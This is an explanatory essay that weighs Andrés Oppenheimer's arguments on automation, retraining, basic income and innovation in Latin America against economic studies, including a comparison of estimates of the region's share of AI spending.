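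The dermatologist is also an easy case, because she keeps plenty of skilled work and earns enough to pay for courses. In his last chapter, Oppenheimer describes Irma, who collected parking fees in a Miami garage until a machine replaced her from one day to the next. The machine took over the payments her employer paid her to handle, but not her teasing conversation with the drivers, which Oppenheimer had come to enjoy. A clerk like her "only has 24 hours to reinvent herself", he told Americas Quarterly. That is too little time to learn statistics or much else that an employer would pay for.

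### Why STEM and soft skills together?

Oppenheimer recommends STEM because people will have to build, repair and understand the machines, and soft skills because he expects machines to do them badly. Ideally, the same person would have both. He wants universities to replace single-subject degrees with ones that combine technology, critical thinking and dealing with people. For example, he imagines a cardiologist with engineering training who could 3-D print a pacemaker for each patient.

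The US job market has rewarded this combination. In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), economist David Deming found that the share of US workers in jobs with a lot of social interaction rose by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. The share in jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social interaction, including many STEM jobs, fell by 3.3 points. Employment and pay grew most strongly in jobs that required both.

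Young adults can learn soft skills, but it is less clear that a course in them will get someone a job. For *Living Up to Expectations* (2017), Paloma Acevedo and colleagues randomly divided applicants to a youth program in the Dominican Republic into three groups. One received vocational training, soft-skills training and an internship, another received only the soft-skills training and internship, and the third received nothing. Women found better work in the short run and had stronger personal skills years later. Men did worse in the job market at first, although the damage seemed to fade.

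### Is learning to code still good advice?

Programming is one of the fields that Cipolla picks out from the book as most promising, and it has changed more than almost any other since 2018. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review that work. An AI company will be ahead of most employers, but beginners who can only write simple code now compete with AI that costs very little.

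Undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12% in fall 2026 and by 18% over two years, Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly. Students seem to expect fewer programming jobs, but they could be wrong. They also turned away from computer science after the dot-com crash of 2000, some years before a long boom in demand for programmers.

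Studies of young workers disagree about how much harm AI has already done. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) describes a milder pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not visibly dropped.

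Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). High interest rates or a weak economy could cause a similar fall. None of these countries is in Latin America, where jobs exposed to AI make up a smaller part of the labor market. Experts quoted in Pérez's *The AI labor apocalypse is on hold (for now)* (2026) expect AI to change the quality of jobs more than their number and to widen the gap between the best-paid and the worst-paid.

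STEM as a whole is still worth studying, even if the pessimists are right about junior programmers. Learning to code usually means learning to write instructions in a particular language, which AI now does well. Mathematical and scientific competence is broader and includes turning a vague problem into a precise one, noticing when an answer is implausible and knowing what the data can't prove. Engineers need these abilities to review AI-written code, and nurses need them to judge software alerts.

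Mathematical ability doesn't guarantee a job either. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so the mathematicians in Oppenheimer's column are less safe than he thought. But most workers use mathematics as a tool in other jobs. Most 15-year-olds in Latin America lack basic mathematics, which is a bigger gap than a lack of programming skills.

In *¿Qué trabajos desaparecerán y cuáles permanecerán con la tecnología?* (2019), González and Ríos, two business students at Icesi, a university in Cali, Colombia, used Oppenheimer's book to assess the university's 28 undergraduate degrees. They concluded that Icesi needed to teach students more about working with large amounts of data.

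### Can workers retrain?

Oppenheimer thinks one degree will no longer last a career because most of the "hard" knowledge that students acquire is useless by the time they graduate. He wants universities to serve people of all ages so that graduates can return to update their knowledge throughout their lives. He exaggerates, since calculus and anatomy remain useful, but he is right about the newest technical skills. Deming and Kadeem Noray found in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020) that US graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage, which shrinks rapidly as employers demand newer skills.

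The best regional evidence that training can work comes from Colombia. In 2005, its Jóvenes en Acción program offered poor city dwellers aged 18 to 25 three months of classes followed by a three-month internship at a company. The program had more applicants than places, so Orazio Attanasio, Adriana Kugler and Costas Meghir arranged a lottery and followed some 4,000 applicants. *Subsidizing Vocational Training for Disadvantaged Youth in Colombia* (2011) reports that women who received an offer earned 19.6% more than women who did not, and were about seven percentage points more likely to have paid work. The effects on men were smaller. Attanasio and other colleagues later found in social-security records that the gains in formal employment and earnings had lasted for years.

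Most programs achieve much less. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Youth Training in the Dominican Republic* (2011), David Card and colleagues found no clear effect on employment in an earlier trial of the Dominican program. David McKenzie reviewed trials from many developing countries in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017) and concluded that vocational training typically gets a job for only two or three of every 100 people offered it. Colombia's program may have succeeded partly because its internships let employers try out young people they would not otherwise have considered.

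Chile instead relies on companies, which can deduct training costs from their taxes, up to about 1% of their payroll. In *An Evaluation of Training Programs Financed by Public Funds in Chile* (2012), Jorge Rodríguez and Sergio Urzúa compared the job records of trained and untrained workers and found little or no gain in employment or pay. This is unsurprising, since many of the courses last only about 20 hours. The comparison was not randomized, but it gives governments little reason to expect a tax break alone to prepare workers for new occupations.

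The Colombian and Dominican trials, which covered young jobseekers, also leave out the people Oppenheimer worries about most, older workers who have lost their jobs. The United States has better evidence on displaced adults. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed workers in Washington State who had lost long-held jobs in the early 1990s. A year of community college raised men's long-term earnings by about 9% and women's by about 13%. Technical, mathematics and science courses raised earnings the most, while less technical courses raised them little or not at all.

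This finding supports both retraining and STEM, but the gain took a year of study at a subsidized college. Workers also chose whether to enroll, so some of the gain may be due to more determined workers enrolling.

### The problem of informal work

About half of Latin American workers work informally. A street vendor, for example, has no employer to pay for a course and no tax bill to deduct it from. She loses a morning's sales if she spends the morning studying. If her trade disappears, she has no unemployment insurance to support her while she learns another.

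Formal jobs do not last long enough to solve the training problem. The Inter-American Development Bank reports that workers in the region often move between formal and informal jobs. Those aged 30 to 34 have spent an average of 4.3 years with their current company, compared with more than six in the OECD. Employers who expect workers to leave have less reason to train them, since a competitor may get the benefit.

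Cheap labor also makes buying machines less urgent for companies, according to another Inter-American Development Bank article. This gives workers more time to prepare, but it also means few local companies will pay extra for someone who can use the latest technology.

Free online courses, which Oppenheimer praises, spare workers tuition fees, but workers still need time to study. *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), a study of Harvard and MIT courses by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, found that only about 3% of participants finished in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. To help trainees attend, Jóvenes en Acción gave them a small daily allowance for transport and lunch, and gave mothers of young children a larger one to help with childcare.

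### Who pays?

Kirkus Reviews summarizes Oppenheimer's message as saying that personal and professional preparation is the best defense. Other writers on the region give institutions more of the responsibility. The Inter-American Development Bank expects a worker to hold perhaps five different jobs in a career and wants companies and governments to help with each change. In *El futuro del trabajo en América Latina*, the former Chilean minister Bitar (2020) proposes mass training programs and social protection for workers during the transition.

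Oppenheimer considers a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a way to support people without work. He asks whether Latin America could afford one when many governments can't sustain their existing social programs. Many economists told him it could, because universal subsidies for electricity, water and transport already cost more. He also reports the objection that people would stop working or spend the money on alcohol and drugs. He suggests asking recipients for community service in return. Someone with little schooling might clean a park for five hours a week, and someone with more might tutor a child who is behind in mathematics.

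The evidence gives little support to the fear that cash payments make people idle. *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (2017), by Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, reexamined seven randomized trials of cash payments to poor families, including trials in Mexico, Honduras and Nicaragua, and found no systematic reduction in work. Those payments were smaller than a full basic income, so the trials don't show how a larger payment would affect work.

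Argentina has tried something close to Oppenheimer's exchange. During the crisis of 2002, its Plan Jefes y Jefas paid around two million people 150 pesos a month in return for at least 20 hours a week of community work, training or similar activities. Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion found in *Social Protection in a Crisis* (2004) that the program reduced extreme poverty and brought many people who had not been looking for jobs into the workforce. It also paid many families who did not qualify and missed others who did. A government that wanted millions of people to clean parks and teach mathematics would have the same trouble checking who qualified, and would also have to organize the work.

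Some economists propose a tax on robots to pay for income support. The Inter-American Development Bank notes that robots are capital and that governments already tax income from capital. It has no comparable figures to show whether the region taxes robots more lightly than workers.

Oppenheimer also expects working hours to keep falling, as they have for generations, and people to spend more time on conversation, reading and music. Shorter hours would be welcome for employees whose salaries stay the same, but people who earn money by the day would earn less.

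A basic income could give workers some time to study, but they would still need courses worth taking. Singapore, one of Oppenheimer's models for schools, gives citizens aged 25 and over credit to spend on approved courses, and in 2024 it added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over. A Latin American version would also have to replace some of the earnings that informal workers lose while they study. Colombia's daily allowance did this on a very small scale for young people, many of whom had little income to lose.

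## How does he propose to build an economy based on innovation?

Retrained workers still need employers, and in *¡Crear o morir!* Oppenheimer looks for companies that might hire them. He often meets inventive Latin Americans, many of them in the United States, so his question about why the region has no Steve Jobs is about what stops such people at home.

In the Madrid talk that Garcinuño reported, Oppenheimer used a cup of coffee to show how much more ideas earn than raw materials. He said about 1% of the price at a Starbucks in the United States or Europe goes to the Latin American grower and the other 99% to the knowledge economy. The grower's share is tiny, but much of the rest pays for rent, milk and the barista's wages, which a country can't capture by inventing things.

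Natalia Urriza and Melisa Manzanal, who reviewed the book for an Argentine management journal in 2016, describe the explanations he considers. One is red tape. A Spaniard told him that Jobs could not have started Apple in Spain because the law there doesn't allow anyone to start a company in a garage. Another is a state that does too little, so that science parks lack money or exist only on paper. He also considers a culture of obedience and the shame of failure.

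Oppenheimer himself sees problems with some of these explanations. Mexico and Chile cut the number of steps for opening a company to the US level, but no new Bill Gates appeared. South Korea is also hierarchical but innovates far more than Latin America. When he asked people in Silicon Valley about its success, they attributed it to the people there, not to the government or incentives. He concluded that creativity is a social process that depends on varied, well-educated people meeting and exchanging ideas.

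### The five keys

The last chapter makes five recommendations, which Jason Marczak lists in his review for AS/COA:

1. Create a culture of innovation, with "collective enthusiasm for creativity" and no shame in failure.
2. Promote education for innovation, which teaches pupils to process information and be creative.
3. Adopt laws that foster innovation, by making it easier to open a business, respecting intellectual property and changing bankruptcy rules.
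4. Invest in innovation.
5. Build an educational culture with a global outlook.

The first key relies on imitation, because young people copy the people their society admires. *Benditos emprendedores* (Moser, 2015) quotes Oppenheimer as saying that creativity is only one leg of the table, and that the other three are veneration of innovators, tolerance of individual failure and an obsession with good education. His best example is Gastón Acurio, the chef who made Peruvian cooking a source of national pride and a reason to visit Peru.

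Acurio shows that innovation doesn't require a laboratory, but he had advantages besides culture. His father was a senator, he trained in Paris, and he opened his first restaurant with money from family and friends. Oppenheimer (2018) later quoted Alec Ross, a former innovation adviser at the US State Department, who complained that Latin American investors care most about who an entrepreneur's parents are.

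Oppenheimer values tolerance of failure because great inventors usually fail several times before they succeed. If one bankruptcy ruins a founder's finances and reputation, few founders will try again. John Armour and Douglas Cumming compared 15 countries in Europe and North America in *Bankruptcy Law and Entrepreneurship* (2008) and found more self-employment where bankrupt people could clear their debts sooner. But lenders also respond to the law, so a good one would have to free failed founders from their debts without discouraging lending. Brazil strengthened the rights of secured creditors in 2005, and Jacopo Ponticelli and Leonardo Alencar found in *Court Enforcement, Bank Loans, and Firm Investment* (2016) that companies then borrowed and invested more where courts worked quickly.

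Oppenheimer's model for education is Salman Khan, whose free online lessons make flipped classes possible. Bruno Ferman, Lucas Finamor and Lycia Lima tested weekly Khan Academy sessions in Brazilian public schools for *Are Public Schools Ready to Integrate Math Classes with Khan Academy?* (2019). Pupils' attitudes to mathematics improved, but on average their scores did not.

Simpler business registration has had modest benefits, but it doesn't turn new shops into innovative companies like Apple. Mexico introduced a fast registration system city by city, and Miriam Bruhn found in *License to Sell* (2011) that it increased the number of registered businesses by 5%. The new owners had mostly been employees before.

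Investment helped Emiliano Kargieman, an Argentine, build small satellites for less than €100,000 each. Some of it was public, since Argentina's science ministry sponsored the first satellite his company launched, in 2013. But money alone is often not enough. Chile gives grants to new companies through its Start-Up Chile program, and Juanita González-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee found in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018) that cash and office space made no difference by themselves, but that companies did better when they also received training and mentoring.

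Jordi Muñoz's story supports the case for a global outlook. He arrived in the United States from Mexico at 20 without papers, a job or a degree, and posted about his homemade drones on a blog run by Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired. In 2009 the two founded 3D Robotics, which soon had more than 200 employees and 28,000 customers. After the book was published, 3D Robotics lost the consumer market to the Chinese company DJI, and it stopped making drones in 2016. Being close to Shenzhen's factories and suppliers helped DJI improve its models faster and sell them for less.

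Oppenheimer also praises Brazil, Chile and Mexico for paying students to study abroad, but those students may have little reason to return. *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial 2025* (Soto, Durán et al., 2026) reports that AI specialists keep leaving Latin America because local employers offer them too few good opportunities.

Muñoz made his name in California and Luis von Ahn built Duolingo in Pittsburgh. Their success supports Oppenheimer's view that surroundings matter more than talent. But it can't show which features of their surroundings mattered, because the United States has more capital, better universities and a bigger market as well as forgiving bankruptcy laws.

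### R&D spending and patents

In Madrid, Oppenheimer said that Latin America's R&D spending was 0.5% of GDP, compared with 4.2% in Israel and South Korea. Those figures date from about 2015. By 2023, according to the OECD, Israel had reached 6.3% and South Korea 5.0%, while Latin America was still at around 0.6%. Brazil spends more than 1% and accounts for over half of the regional total. Chile spends about 0.4%, Mexico about 0.3% and Peru less than 0.2%.

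Governments alone can't close this gap. Companies carry out nearly four-fifths of South Korea's R&D, whereas governments pay for more than half of Latin America's. In *The Innovation Paradox* (2017), Xavier Cirera and William Maloney argue that companies in poorer countries invest little in innovation because they lack the managers, skills and finance to profit from it. A larger research budget would do little to help a company that has none of these.

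According to the book, all of Latin America registers fewer than a tenth as many patents as South Korea. In Madrid, Oppenheimer put the numbers at 1,000 for Latin America and 18,000 for South Korea, and said that US inventors had registered almost 300,000. The US number is wrong, because the US patent office granted about 298,000 patents in 2015 and more than half went to foreigners, including the 18,000 that went to South Koreans.

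His comparison between Latin America and South Korea still holds. In 2024 South Koreans filed 23,851 applications under the international patent treaty, and Latin Americans filed fewer than 2,000. But patent counts leave out some of the innovation he admires most, because Acurio's cooking produces no patents and von Ahn's company is American.

### Culture or industrial policy?

South Korea's success is hard to explain with the five keys. In 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government began a campaign to build up a handful of industries, including steel, shipbuilding, chemicals and electronics. State-controlled banks lent to a few large family conglomerates at low interest rates. In return, the government demanded results, especially exports, as the economist Alice Amsden explained in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989). Nathan Lane found in *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) that the chosen industries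 grew faster than the rest during the campaign and kept their lead after it ended in 1979. Industries that bought their products also benefited.

Size and finance helped Korean companies survive their mistakes. Samsung lost money on memory chips for years in the 1980s while the group's other businesses covered the losses. This was also tolerance of failure, but it came from a rich parent company rather than a public that admired entrepreneurs. Attitudes may also change after an economy grows. Ha-Joon Chang notes in *Bad Samaritans* (2007) that Western visitors in the early twentieth century described the Japanese and Koreans as lazy.

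Even Silicon Valley owes more to government than Oppenheimer's informants told him. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), Mariana Mazzucato shows that US public agencies financed much of the research behind the iPhone, including the internet and GPS. Steve Jobs combined these technologies brilliantly, but Apple did not have to pay to invent them.

Industrial policy doesn't always work, as Latin America's experience shows. Governments there also backed chosen industries, often by protecting them from foreign competition without making them export. In the 1980s Brazil kept out most foreign small computers, and Brazilians paid high prices for outdated local machines. South Korea's planners also had a well-schooled workforce, which supports Oppenheimer's emphasis on education.

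Latin America's recent startup boom is easier to explain by finance than by culture. Venture capital investment in the region rose from about $1 billion in 2017 to nearly $16 billion in 2021, then fell by about three-quarters in two years, according to the investors' association LAVCA. Attitudes to failure can't have changed that quickly. Six countries now have "unicorns", private startups worth at least $1 billion. Soto and colleagues suggest, as Oppenheimer would, that low tolerance of risk and weak entrepreneurial culture may hold back the region's other countries, but they don't test this.

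Oppenheimer comes closest to answering the case for industrial policy in his 2018 column, where Ross says that governments should work with banks and venture capitalists to remove obstacles such as the lack of capital. Oppenheimer agrees, and adds that countries should start by putting innovation at the center of their political agendas. So he wants the state to be involved, but he doesn't say which industries it should support or what companies should have to achieve in return, and South Korea's policy depended on both.

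Marczak also wanted more detail. He calls the book captivating and a must-read, but finds it "light on precise recommendations for specific countries" and thinks the stories sometimes obscure the argument about national policy. Other reviewers were kinder, with Moser calling it fascinating and Urriza and Manzanal recommending it as a song to life and hope. Neither review discusses whether the five keys would work.

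### The region's share of AI spending

In his July 2025 column on AI, Oppenheimer is more relaxed about raw materials than he was in 2014. Several technology entrepreneurs had told him that Latin America was so far behind that it should concentrate on food, energy and tourism. Von Ahn recommended AI applications for farming and tourism, since "humans will keep eating avocados". Raúl Katz, who co-wrote the study that prompted the column, said even farmers would need AI, which can measure soil moisture and estimate how much seed or fertilizer to use. Oppenheimer concludes that the region does not have to choose between commodities and technology, because every industry should adopt AI.

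Jung and Katz (2025) calculated in *Impacto económico de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* that the region accounted for 1.6% of world AI spending in 2023, the figure Oppenheimer cites. Spending in proportion to the region's 6.3% share of the world economy would have been about four times as high, at $10.5 billion. To reach the world average relative to GDP, Brazil and Chile would have to spend about three times as much as they do, and Argentina about seven times.

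Jung and Katz's figure, which Oppenheimer calls investment, counts what the region's users pay for AI servers, cloud services and software. It doesn't measure how much AI the region invents, and much of the money goes to foreign suppliers.

Soto and colleagues put the region's share at 1.12%, compared with its 6.6% share of world GDP. Their figure covers investment in AI and AI companies, and Argentina accounts for more than half of the regional total. In Jung and Katz's data, Argentina accounts for less than 6%, so the two studies must measure different things, and the difference between 1.56% and 1.12% doesn't show a decline. Arvizu (2026), in *From emerging player to contender*, confuses the measures by presenting the 1.12% as a share of AI spending. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* warns that such figures often mix different kinds of investment.

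A better figure to compare with Oppenheimer's comes from *Who captures value in the AI economy?* (Rovira, 2026), a presentation for the UN commission that published Jung and Katz's study. The presentation puts the region's share of AI spending in 2025 at 2.6%, or $11.3 billion.

| Source | What it counts | Region's share | Share of world GDP | Compared with a proportionate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
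| Jung and Katz | AI spending by users, 2023 | 1.56% | 6.3% | About a quarter |
| Soto and colleagues | Investment in AI and AI companies, 2025 report | 1.12% | 6.6% | About a sixth |
| Rovira | AI spending, 2025 | 2.6% | 6.3% | About two-fifths |

Rovira uses data from the research firm IDC, as do Jung and Katz. Rovira includes the Caribbean, and the categories of spending may also differ. The region has probably caught up a little since 2023, but the two figures don't show by how much.

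### Is it enough to use other countries' AI?

Jung and Katz associate a 1% rise in AI spending with a 0.036% rise in GDP, which implies extraordinary returns. Brazil's AI spending rose by $155 million between 2021 and 2023. In their model, that increase accounts for about $10 billion of output, or roughly $65 for every extra dollar. They tried to separate cause from effect, but their estimate probably still reflects other changes in growing economies, so it is not a reliable guide to what a government would gain by spending more.

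Latin Americans have been quick to use foreign AI. Rovira reports that they make up 11% of the world's internet users but account for 14% of its AI web traffic. The region's companies have been slower, with 9.1% using AI compared with 20.2% in the OECD. In a survey of about 130 business leaders for the World Economic Forum's *Latin America in the Intelligent Age* (2026), only 23% of organizations were getting any economic value from AI, and 6% significant value.

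Older technologies followed a similar path. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies have reached poor countries faster and faster over the past two centuries, but that these countries have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. Foreign AI could therefore make Latin America richer without much local invention if ordinary companies learn to use it well.

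Katz told Oppenheimer that more than 95% of the region's companies are small or medium-sized and lack the money or skilled staff to adopt AI. He wants technology institutes across each country to help them, as in Germany and Japan. A Colombian experiment suggests this could work. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (2022), by Leonardo Iacovone, William Maloney and David McKenzie, compares individual advice for auto-parts companies with cheaper advice in small groups. Both improved management, but only the group advice led to significant growth. An institute that advised groups of local firms on AI would be cheaper than most industrial policy and more specific than the five keys.

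Some foreign technology needs local research before it works. Soybeans from temperate countries grew badly in Brazil's tropical savanna until Embrapa, the state agricultural research company, and its partners developed suitable varieties and ways to treat the acid soil. Ariel Akerman and colleagues estimate in *Public R&D Meets Economic Development* (2025) that Embrapa's work more than doubled Brazil's agricultural productivity. AI that advises farmers may also need to be adapted to local soils and crops. Kilimo, an Argentine company that Arvizu describes, already uses AI to manage irrigation.

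Oppenheimer warns of job losses and migration if the region fails to adopt AI, but adoption could also hurt some workers. Jung and Katz found that AI spending raised the productivity of workers with higher education, and warn that AI could replace workers without it. In Brazil and Mexico, only 22% of people over 25 have a college degree, compared with 52% in the United States, so a country could follow his advice and produce more but still leave many workers worse off.
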